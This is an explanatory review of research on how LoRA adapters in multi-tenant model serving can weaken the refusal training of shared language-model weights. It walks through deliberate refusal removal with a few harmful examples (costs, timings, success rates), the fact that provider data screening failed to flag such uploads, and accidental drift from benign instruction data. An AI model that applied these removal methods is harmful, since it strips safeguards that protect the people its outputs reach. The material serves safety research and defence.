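# Can per-user adapters quietly erode the safety training in shared model weights?

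## What a per-user adapter is and how it can change refusal

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer sets by training. Companies that offer such a model to many customers usually keep one set of shared weights instead of a full copy for each customer. They give each customer an adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters that changes how the model answers. An adapter can make the model write in a firm's house style, sort documents by the firm's own labels, or predict how one person would rate a product. A service trains a per-user adapter on a single person's or customer's data and uses it only for their requests.

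The developer also trains the shared model to decline requests for harmful help, and tests whether it does. The adapter is trained later on someone else's data, so those tests don't show whether the refusals persist afterward. Researchers have been measuring that since at least 2023.

### Refusal is a behavior of the weights

Safety training usually has two parts. Developers first train the model on many requests paired with good answers, which for harmful requests are refusals. Then people rate alternative answers, and further training makes the better-rated kind more likely. After this training, the most probable continuation of a harmful request is the opening words of a refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is asked how to rob a bank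 and answers, "I can't fulfill that request."

A model's refusal comes out of the same matrix multiplications that produce a recipe or a poem, not from a list of forbidden topics or code that checks requests against one. (A provider can add a guard model, a separate program that blocks requests or answers.) Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that, because safety training lives in the weights, it may hold against people who can only type prompts but carries no assurance once those people can also train the model.

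For every token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traced refusal to one direction in these activations. Removing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless instructions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal, although steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. On either account, refusal depends on activations that ordinary layers compute, so a change to those layers can shift the activations.

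Training an adapter is a form of fine-tuning, which Qi and colleagues describe as finding the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimizes the sum of −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ). Here uᵢ is the user's message in training example i, sᵢ is the standing instructions, aᵢ is the desired answer, and p is the probability the changed model gives to that answer. The sum covers only the customer's examples. If those are all about invoices, no term increases when the model stops refusing to plan a bank robbery.

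### The arithmetic of LoRA

Retraining every weight for every customer would leave the provider with a full model per customer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which has become the commonest kind of adapter. Take one weight matrix W of the model, with d rows and k columns. It turns an input vector x, the activations that arrive from earlier in the network, into the output Wx. LoRA keeps W frozen and puts in its place

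W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, typically around 8 or 16. The constant α sets the strength of the update, and dividing by r reduces the retuning needed when the rank changes. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the shared one. Any later difference in its refusals comes from the adapter's training.

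Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096, the width of a typical model with seven billion parameters. It holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, for a total of 131,072, or 1/128 as many as W. Rank 16 is a realistic choice. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, read the configuration files of 7,051 public LoRA adapters and found a median rank of 16. Three quarters of the adapters adapted all seven linear matrices in each block of the model.

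Adapters save a lot of storage. Hu and colleagues calculated the savings for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and takes up 350 GB. An adapter of rank 4, applied to only two kinds of matrix, took 35 MB. Storing a hundred customized models therefore took about 354 GB, instead of the 35 TB needed for full copies.

A small adapter can still make a large change to the model. The product BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and it can alter all 16.8 million entries of W. The rank r limits the variety of the change, because A reduces the input to r numbers and B turns those numbers into a mixture of r output patterns. The formula doesn't limit how large the entries of A and B can grow.

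*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) uses private adapters as a comparison method. Each user has a LoRA fitted to their own history of inputs and outputs, on top of Llama-2-7B. Each adapter has 4.19 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the model, and the adapters for 1,024 users take up about 8.6 GB. The adapters also overlap considerably. On four tasks, 32 directions learned from one group of users captured between 54 and 68 percent of the "update energy" (roughly, the squared size of the changes) in other users' adapters. If one of these shared directions affected refusal, many users' adapters would have the same fault. This is only a possibility, since the comparison concerned personalization, not safety.

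### One model, many adapters

A provider can use a finished adapter in two ways. It can add the update into W once and run the merged model, which costs nothing extra per token but ties up a full copy of the weights for one customer. Or it can leave W alone and compute the adapter's contribution on the side. Multi-tenant serving, in which many users' adapters run on one copy of the shared weights, normally relies on computing it on the side, and one line of algebra makes this possible:

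W′x = Wx + (α/r)BAx

The term Wx involves only shared weights, so the server can compute it for all users at once. *Scute* (Walker and Baraniuk, 2026) describes the schedule. The server gathers tokens from many users' requests into a batch and sorts them by adapter. At each adapted layer, it computes the shared product for the whole batch in one operation. It then multiplies each user's tokens by that user's A (the "shrink", from 4,096 numbers to 16 in the example above), multiplies the result by that user's B (the "expand", back to 4,096), and adds the output to the shared product. For one token, the shared product takes 16.8 million multiplications and the adapter takes 131,072. vLLM and SGLang, two serving programs in production use, follow this design.

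*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of serving many adapters at scale. The system kept all adapters in main memory and copied to the graphics processor only those the current batch needed. On a single Nvidia A100 with 80 GB, running Llama-7B with rank-8 adapters, it handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. A set-up that kept a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter handled 2.04 requests per second with 5 adapters and ran out of memory at 100.

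Large collections of adapters also exist in practice. In *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) analyzed a week of traffic in October 2025 at an unnamed company with more than a thousand adapters in production. For one model in one region, five adapters took over 70 percent of the requests, and each of the others received well under 1 percent. *MinT* (2026), a report from the developer Mind Lab, describes a catalog of one million adapter revisions, or saved versions. The servers load only a small set of them at a time. Most research tests are far smaller. Among the 47 serving systems for which Kliukovkin could find a figure, the median main experiment used 20 adapters.

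A customer with an adapter never receives the output of the shared weights alone, because the adapter's term is added at every adapted layer. Testing whether the shared model refuses therefore doesn't test the model this customer uses. Freezing W prevents one customer's training from spoiling another's model, and it lets the provider get the original back by leaving out the adapter. But keeping the shared weights unchanged doesn't guarantee that refusal is preserved, because refusal depends on the combined output of W and the adapter.

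### A small change that crosses a threshold

A toy layer shows how few parameters can be enough to change refusal. Suppose the layer takes in three numbers about a request: how strongly it calls for a numbered list, how formal it is, and how harmful it is. Its weight matrix W is the identity matrix, so it outputs the same three numbers. The model refuses whenever the third output, the refusal score, is at least 0.5. It therefore refuses a harmful request with the values (1.0, 0.3, 0.8) and answers a harmless one with the values (1.0, 0.3, 0.1).

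We now add a rank-one adapter with α = 1. Its row A = (0, 0, 1) picks out the harmfulness, and its column B = (0, 0, −0.5) subtracts half of that amount from the refusal score. The only nonzero entry in their product BA is −0.5, in the bottom right corner.

| Output | Harmful request, shared weights | Harmful request, with adapter | Harmless request, shared weights | Harmless request, with adapter |
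|---|---|---|---|---|
| List format | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Formality | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Refusal score | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| What the model does | refuses | complies | answers | answers |

Someone who tried the adapted model on harmless requests would notice no change, because it still answers them in the same format and with the same formality. The size of the adapter's entries matters more than their number. With −0.25 in place of −0.5, the harmful request would score 0.6 and the model would still refuse, even though the adapter would have the same number of parameters. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-one adapter has 8,192 parameters, about 0.05% of the number in the matrix.

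When the server always picks the most probable next token, a real model behaves much as if it had a threshold of this kind, though it contains no explicit one. A slight shift in probabilities can replace the first word of a refusal with the first word of an answer, and the model then tends to continue with the answer.

There is also some evidence that real refusals fail in this way. Cao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests in the original models. After fine-tuning, the same probes still separated them at the end of the request. But in the models that now refused less, many harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side and below the original threshold just before the answer began. Similarly, the toy layer's input still contains the harmfulness of 0.8, and the harmful request still scores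 higher than the harmless one, but no longer high enough for a refusal. However, a probe shows what a researcher can read from the activations, which may not be what the model's answer depends on.

### Measuring the loss

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Harmful compliance is the share that it carries out; papers often call this the attack success rate, even when there was no attack. The two need not add up to 100 percent, because some answers are neither. Cao and colleagues had two language models label every answer as a refusal, a deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance, or incoherent text, and they counted only compliance as harmful. Suppose that out of 100 harmful requests a shared model refuses 95, deflects 3 and complies with 2, and that with an adapter it refuses 70, deflects 27 and complies with 3. The refusal rate has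 fallen by 25 points and harmful compliance has risen by one, so neither number alone describes the change well.

Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Any assessment should measure it, because a model that declines every request refuses all the harmful ones but is useless. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines drift in safety behavior to include changes in both directions. It distinguishes drift, which needs no trigger, from backdoors, where the bad behavior appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

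Safety drift is always measured by comparison, either between the shared model and the same model with an adapter or between two versions of an adapter, so the starting point matters a great deal. Before any fine-tuning, the harmful compliance rate in the experiments of Cao and colleagues was 0.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 24.3 percent for Ministral-8B. A rate of 25 percent after fine-tuning would be a large increase for Llama but almost no change for Ministral. Comparing results across papers is even harder because they can use different measures. Qi and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4 grade answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5 and reported the share with the worst grade, which differs from the share of answers labeled compliant.

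### Three routes to erosion, and what makes it quiet

Someone can deliberately remove a model's refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. A different set of ten examples, with no openly harmful content, had much the same effect, so screening the training data for harmful text is not enough to prevent this.

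They can also disappear by accident. A customer may upload years of support transcripts or chat logs that happen to include a few harmful requests with compliant answers. The risk depends on the harmful fraction, the share of such examples in the training data. The GPT-3.5 result suggests this could happen but doesn't establish it, because those ten examples were the entire training set, while accidental ones would be scattered among thousands of ordinary examples.

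Lastly, the data may contain nothing harmful. Some benign datasets still weaken refusal, and neither a filter nor a careful human reader would find anything in them to remove.

This division differs a little from that of Qi and colleagues, who sort the risks by whether the data are openly harmful, covertly harmful, or benign, because intent also matters to a provider. Covertly harmful data are a form of deliberate removal, while openly harmful examples can be included unintentionally.

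The loss of safety training goes unnoticed when the adapter does its task well and nobody tests its safety. Qi and colleagues imagine a chatbot for high school students whose developer trusts the original safety training, takes no precautions during fine-tuning, and ends up with a tutor that can produce harmful material far outside its subject. Tests of its teaching would not reveal this, and neither would the usual tests of personalization. Sui and colleagues compare methods on twelve measures, which cover classification accuracy, errors in predicted ratings, and word overlap with reference texts, and a model could do well on all twelve even if its adapter had removed its refusals.

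Serving systems do little to fill the gap. None of the 62 that Kliukovkin examined addresses the admission of untrusted adapters. In *MinT*, the service checks that a new adapter revision matches the shared model and makes it available once it has loaded. Customers can run evaluations, but they choose what to evaluate. The cost of testing every adapter for refusal grows with the number of adapters. Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute because most adapters get very little traffic, and someone who uses a private adapter to draft e-mail may never send it a harmful request.

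## Removing safety training on purpose: Llama 2-Chat 70B

In 2023, Meta released the weights of Llama 2-Chat, a family of models that had undergone extensive safety training. The largest has 70 billion parameters, and Llama 2 70B was then the most capable model that anyone could download. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported that they had removed nearly all of the 70B chat model's refusals with a LoRA adapter. They did this to test how well safety training holds up against someone who has the weights.

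Lermen and colleagues already had reason to expect that fine-tuning could weaken safety training. Qi and colleagues had raised the harmful compliance of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8 to 88.8 percent with ten harmful examples, and to 91.8 percent with a hundred. Llama-2-7b-Chat, the smallest model in Meta's family, went from 0.3 to 50 percent with ten examples and to about 80 percent with fifty. The ten-example Llama run updated the weights only five times. In these runs, however, every update could change any parameter of the model, which a customer's adapter cannot do. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA on a model ten times as large as Llama-2-7b-Chat.

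### Five refusals in 783 questions

The work used a single GPU (graphics processor) and cost less than $200 for the training data and GPU rental. The researchers made adapters for the versions of Llama 2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. A 2024 revision of the paper adds Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral.

The researchers measured refusals on two sets of prompts. AdvBench, an existing set, has 520 harmful instructions. The 70B model with its adapter refused five of them, about 1 percent. The researchers found AdvBench repetitive (24 of its instructions are variations on how to build a bomb), so they built their own set, RefusalBench. Its core has 783 questions in seven categories, such as harassment and hacking. The original model refused 744 of these, 95 percent. With the adapter it refused five, with no more than two refusals in any category.

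The test after training included 103 added questions about copyright, which the training data did not cover. The refusal rate over all 886 questions was 1.9 percent, which works out to about a dozen refusals among the copyright questions. The adapter had therefore weakened refusal well beyond the subjects of its training examples. This is a fairly mild test, though, since many of the copyright questions are close to harmless.

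Lermen and colleagues also compared the adapter with a simple jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around refusals. The original Llama 2-Chat models still refused 35 to 55 percent of the AdvBench instructions under the jailbreak, while the 7B and 70B models with adapters refused none.

The researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request". On RefusalBench, a person also read all 886 answers from the adapted 70B model, and the researchers used the higher count. An answer that doesn't refuse may still be vague or wrong. The paper includes some disturbing sample answers but doesn't grade the answers systematically, so it reports refusal rates but no figure for harmful compliance.

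The adapter did little damage to the model's general abilities. The 70B model's score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a short passage. Mixtral lost less than one percentage point on each test. Neither test measures skill at harmful tasks, but the results show that the model didn't stop refusing just because the training had ruined its general abilities.

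### From $200 to a few dollars

In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the safety training from Llama 3, Meta's next generation of models. With LoRA, again on one GPU, this took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents for the 8-billion-parameter version, and took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Newer methods reduced the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. Volkov estimates that the same job took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023.

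Scores on exam-style tests again fell very little. On HarmBench, a set of 510 harmful prompts, the model complied about as often as models attacked with the strongest jailbreaks. Volkov warns that this measure counts any attempt to answer, even gibberish, and says only that the harmful answers looked reasonably good to the naked eye.

The finished adapter takes up less than 100 MB. The 70B model takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so the adapter that removes its refusals is less than a thousandth of its size. One person can train such an adapter and share it, and anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can attach it without training. This matters for any service that lets customers upload finished adapters.

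### Tests on newer models

Three papers repeated the attack on more recent models. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) trained LoRA adapters on ten harmful examples as a baseline for its own defense. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used up to a hundred examples on six models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared nine kinds of attack on 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters, then tried LoRA on two larger ones.

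| Source | Model | Harmful examples | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asif and Amiri | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | Harmful compliance | 7% | 69–75% |
| Asif and Amiri | Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | Harmful compliance | not given | 72–79% |
| Asif and Amiri | Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | Harmful compliance | not given | 70–76% |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | Refusal rate | 92–96% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | Refusal rate | 97–99% | 0–1% |

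The ranges for Asif and Amiri cover three sets of harmful prompts, and those for Lee and colleagues cover repeated training runs. Asif and Amiri give no starting value for the two Qwen models, so readers can't tell how much of the models' harmful compliance the adapter caused. Their refusal and compliance rates add up to 100 percent for both models on every prompt set, so they must have counted lectures and evasive answers as either refusals or compliance.

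Lee and colleagues scored refusal and harmfulness separately, which the 2023 experiment did not do. Training on a hundred examples cut the refusal rates of their six models from 91–100 percent to at most 6 percent. A guard model from Meta then rated 84 to 98 percent of the answers unsafe, compared with at most 9 percent before the training. This suggests the models were mostly giving harmful answers, not just leaving out the usual refusal phrases. The number of examples needed to produce this change varied by model.

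Hossain and colleagues come closest to measuring how much less effective an attack is when it trains only a low-rank adapter. For each model and attack, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on a harder version of MMLU by no more than a tenth. They graded answers with StrongREJECT, which scores how compliant, specific and convincing each answer is from 0 to 1. On harmful data, LoRA was almost as effective as fine-tuning every parameter, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.82 respectively.

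When the researchers dropped the limit on lost ability and chose configurations for harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the exam questions from 59 to 18 percent. Such a model may comply with any request but be of little practical help.

Larger models were not more resistant either. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Five of the 21 smaller models had extra training meant to resist such attacks, but it helped little. All the models in these three papers came out before 2026, so the results do not show whether the newest open-weight models are equally easy to strip of safety training. A later section covers attempts to block the removal during fine-tuning.

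### Why so little training is enough

Developers spend far more effort on safety training than these attackers spent on undoing it. A leading explanation for the imbalance comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest of the model's behavior much as it was. The probability of a harmful answer is a product of two factors:

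P(harmful answer | request) = P(harmful opening | request) × P(harmful rest | request, harmful opening)

Suppose a model without safety training has 0.8 for the first factor and 0.9 for the second, so it gives the harmful answer with probability 0.72. Safety training could bring this down to 0.009 by cutting the first factor to 0.01 and leaving the second unchanged. The model would then look safe in tests, but an adapter would only have to restore the opening.

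There is good evidence that safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of the answers in the models studied. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases. The base version, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time. When the researchers made it start with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. So a model that has never learned to refuse will usually continue a refusal once it has begun one. When the researchers instead gave the safety-trained model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases. They also compared the two models' next-token probabilities along harmful answers and found by far the largest differences at the first few tokens.

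Fine-tuning also acts most strongly on the first few tokens of an answer. The training loss, −log p, is largest for the tokens the model finds least likely. A safety-trained model might give the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9, and a later word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of only 0.7. The early tokens therefore dominate the first updates. Qi, Panda and colleagues observed this pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a hundred harmful examples. Harmful compliance rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

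They then intervened on the supposed cause, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. They changed the training objective to keep the probabilities of the first five answer tokens close to the original model's. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples raised harmful compliance to 88.9 percent with the ordinary objective, but to only 4.6 percent with the constraint.

Still, safety training must have weaknesses beyond the first few tokens of a response, because extending it past those tokens gave only limited protection against harmful fine-tuning. The same researchers trained a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening. When they supplied five harmful tokens, this model continued harmfully in only 2.8 percent of cases. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break it, although often less thoroughly.

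Researchers also disagree about why safety training ends up shallow. Qi, Panda and colleagues attribute it to the training data, because people who write example answers hardly ever write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to a training signal that is strong at early tokens and fades at later ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the later words of a refusal are so predictable from the earlier ones that training on them teaches the model little. It also argues that the weakness extends beyond the opening, because a disturbance in the middle of an answer can trigger a harmful continuation too.

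Like Cao and colleagues, Lee and colleagues found that probes trained on the original models' internal states still worked after fine-tuning. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the probes scored the harmful one higher in 75 to 99.5 percent of cases. But probes separated the prompts almost as well in three base models that had never had safety training. Models therefore seem to learn the distinction between harmful and harmless requests during their initial training on text. If so, safety training links that distinction to refusal, and an adapter can remove the link without erasing the distinction.

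### From an attacker's adapter to a customer's

Lee and colleagues used adapters of rank 16, which is also the median rank Kliukovkin found among public adapters. An ordinary customer's adapter could therefore remove refusal from a model like these. It won't necessarily do so, because the attackers chose examples that all made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, while a customer's invoices or e-mails don't directly train it to do that.

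Removing refusals on purpose is harder on a hosted service, because the provider can inspect the customer's training data. In 2023 this safeguard was weak. OpenAI's screening flagged none of the hundred openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded, although GPT-4 classified all of them as harmful when they tested it on the same examples. They reported the problem to OpenAI before publication.

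The most relevant figures for accidental loss come from a weakened attack by Hossain and colleagues, in which only 2 percent of the training data was harmful and training stopped after at most 64 steps. Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored 0.39, roughly half its score under the full LoRA attack, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.56, roughly two thirds. This is worrying for anyone who trains adapters on unfiltered chat logs. But the researchers had searched 40 configurations for the most harmful one, whereas a customer would choose the settings that worked best for the task.

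## Losing refusal through harmless data: 138 fine-tuned models

The adapters in the previous section were all trained on harmful examples. Most customers have no such examples, so the more likely danger for them is benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can weaken refusal too. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly. Alpaca has about 50,000 examples generated by an older OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000 written by employees of the software company Databricks. Before training, the researchers removed 2,289 examples that contained safety-related phrases, to imitate a customer who takes no safety precautions.

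Fine-tuning for a single epoch, or one pass through the data, made both models comply with more harmful requests. Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful compliance from 5.5 to 31.8 percent, and Dolly raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 percent. Llama went from 0.3 to 16.1 percent on Alpaca and from 0.6 to 12.1 percent on Dolly. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples had raised compliance far more in both models.

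Using an adapter did not protect Llama. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca with LoRA raised its harmful compliance to 25.2 percent. Full fine-tuning with the same batch size (the number of examples behind each update) raised it to 23.6 percent, or to 46.4 percent with a higher learning rate (which sets the size of each update).

OpenAI's fine-tuning service seems to have changed since then. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used it to train GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly, and the model then complied with harmful requests less often than before. The researchers saw a safety evaluation mentioned in the training log and suspect that OpenAI had added its own safeguards. Open-weight models avoid this complication because researchers control the whole process.

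### Instructions weaken refusal, exam questions mostly don't

The largest of these experiments is by Cao and colleagues (November 2026). They used eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters: seven dense models and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for every model on five datasets. Three of these, Alpaca, Dolly and the programming dataset Code-Alpaca, contain instructions and answers. The other two contain narrow tasks: school mathematics problems in GSM8K and medical exam questions in MedQA.

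Each run used 1,600 examples, in 200 updates of eight examples each. The researchers repeated every run with three random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, and produced 120 adapters in total. They also fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the three instruction datasets, which added 18 models.

All 138 models then responded to 288 harmful requests. Cao and colleagues counted a model's refusal as weakened if its harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 percentage points. By this measure, refusal weakened in 84 models: 66 of the 120 with adapters and all 18 full fine-tunes.

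| Model | Before | After Alpaca, Dolly or Code-Alpaca | After GSM8K | After MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3% | 1.0–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 2.8–3.5% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–25.0% | 22.6–28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 9.7–23.6% | 4.5–5.9% | 1.7–4.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 6.9–47.6% | 24.3–35.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 10.1–35.8% | 0.7–1.7% | 1.0–1.4% |
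| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% | 0.3–0.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 1.0–2.1% | 0.3–2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | 3.1% | 40.6–70.8% | not tested | not tested |

The type of training data made the biggest difference. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven dense models, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. Harmful compliance rose by a median of 22, 22 and 15 points, respectively. Training on mathematics or medical questions changed harmful compliance by only a few points, and sometimes lowered it, except in OLMo-2-13B, where it rose by 23 to 35 points with every seed after training on GSM8K. The reason is unclear.

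*DataRx* (2026) also found that fine-tuning on narrow tasks can weaken refusal, depending on the learning rate and the starting model. Mistral, the least safe of the tested models before fine-tuning, lost a good deal of its refusal behavior even at a low learning rate. Higher learning rates weakened refusal more but usually improved accuracy on the task, so a customer who tunes for accuracy will tend to choose less safe settings.

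An experiment by Fraser and colleagues helps explain why the instruction datasets increase harmful compliance. They had Llama-3.2-1B write new answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained the same model on those answers. Harmful compliance rose much less than it did with the original answers, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions it was lower than before training. So the questions and LoRA training do little harm by themselves, and most of the damage comes from answers that differ from what the model would have written. This is a problem for personalization, because customers train adapters to get answers the model wouldn't otherwise give.

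Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether a few bad examples cause most of the loss of refusal. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their effect on the weights resembled that of harmful examples, then fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 with the least resemblance. Harmful compliance still rose from about 6 percent to 52.7 percent, compared with 76.2 percent after training on 100 random examples. A second ranking method gave 66.7 percent. Careful selection can therefore reduce the loss of refusal, but neither method came close to preventing it.

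### Chance, and the number of trainable parameters

Fine-tuning the same model on the same data can give quite different results depending on the random seed. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34.4, 47.2 or 59.0 percent of the harmful requests. Qwen3-14B had the widest spread: after Code-Alpaca, its three versions complied with 10.1, 13.2 and 35.8 percent. The median difference between the best and worst seed was much smaller, at 5 points. But for 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds weakened refusal under the 10-point rule and others didn't. A provider that retrains a customer's adapter on unchanged data therefore can't rely on the old version's safety test.

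The test itself adds more randomness. Chat services usually sample each word instead of always taking the most probable one, so a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly with five seeds and sampled the answers. After four epochs, compliance with harmful requests ranged from 73 to 82 percent.

Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA in the experiment by Cao and colleagues. On the three instruction datasets, Llama-3.1-8B reached 53.5 to 84.4 percent with full fine-tuning and 34.0 to 59.0 percent with adapters. Guo and colleagues found a much wider gap in short runs. After five epochs on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 75.4 percent of harmful requests when fully fine-tuned, but only 2.4 percent with a LoRA adapter. With 5,000 examples, the adapter version complied with 44.8 percent. Qwen2.5-7B complied less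 often, with 9.1 percent after an adapter was trained on 5,000 examples.

So an adapter may slow the loss of refusal, but it doesn't reliably prevent it. The loss also doesn't always take thousands of examples. Cao and colleagues tested one seed of each LoRA run during training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 updates, or 200 examples, and by a median of 22 points at the end.

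### The model still registers harm

Qi and colleagues had suggested two causes for the damage. The model might forget its safety training as it learns new material, or training it to be helpful might work against training it to be harmless. The refusal rate doesn't show which is responsible, because it falls both when the model's activations no longer separate harmful from harmless requests and when they still separate them but the model answers anyway.

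Cao and colleagues used probes to tell which of these had happened. They trained the probes on each original model, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. A probe multiplies the activations at one layer by learned weights and sums the results into a single score, which is high for harmful requests. The researchers then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned models. This tested whether the information about harmfulness was still present in the same form, whereas newly trained probes would have shown only that it was still present somewhere.

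They read the activations at two positions. The first is the last token of the request, by which point the model has processed the whole request. The second is the last token of the chat template, a few fixed tokens after the request that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The model computes the first word of its answer at this second position.

They used two measures of how well the probes worked. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The other measure, d′, also takes account of distance:

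d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / standard deviation of the scores

Cao and colleagues divided the d′ of each fine-tuned model by that of the original to get the share of the separation that survives. They then took the median of this share over most of the layers in the second half of each model.

At the last token of the request, all 138 models kept between 0.97 and 1.13 times the original separation, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987. This includes a Ministral-8B fine-tune that complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful requests. At the last token of the template, the models with weakened refusal kept a median of 0.38 times the original separation, compared with 0.87 for the others, but the AUROC was still at least 0.981.

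A made-up example shows how the separation can shrink so much while harmful requests still rank above harmless ones. Suppose the original model's harmless requests score 0 on average and its harmful ones score 1, each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the probe's threshold is 0.5. Then d′ is 10. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the harmful average to 0.53 and raises both standard deviations to 0.13, which are close to the median changes in the models with weakened refusal. Then d′ falls to about 4.1, or 0.41 of its old value. About 41 percent of the harmful requests now score below the threshold, but still well above nearly all the harmless ones. In the real models, the probes missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests at this position, against at most 3 percent at the end of the request, and never classified a harmless request as harmful.

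At the end of the request, the scores for harmful and harmless requests remained separate, even in the models that complied most. In this sense, fine-tuning did not erase the distinction between them. The change comes between the end of the request and the start of the answer. The more a model's compliance with harmful requests had risen, the less separation remained at the end of the template, with a rank correlation of −0.87 over all 138 models (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering).

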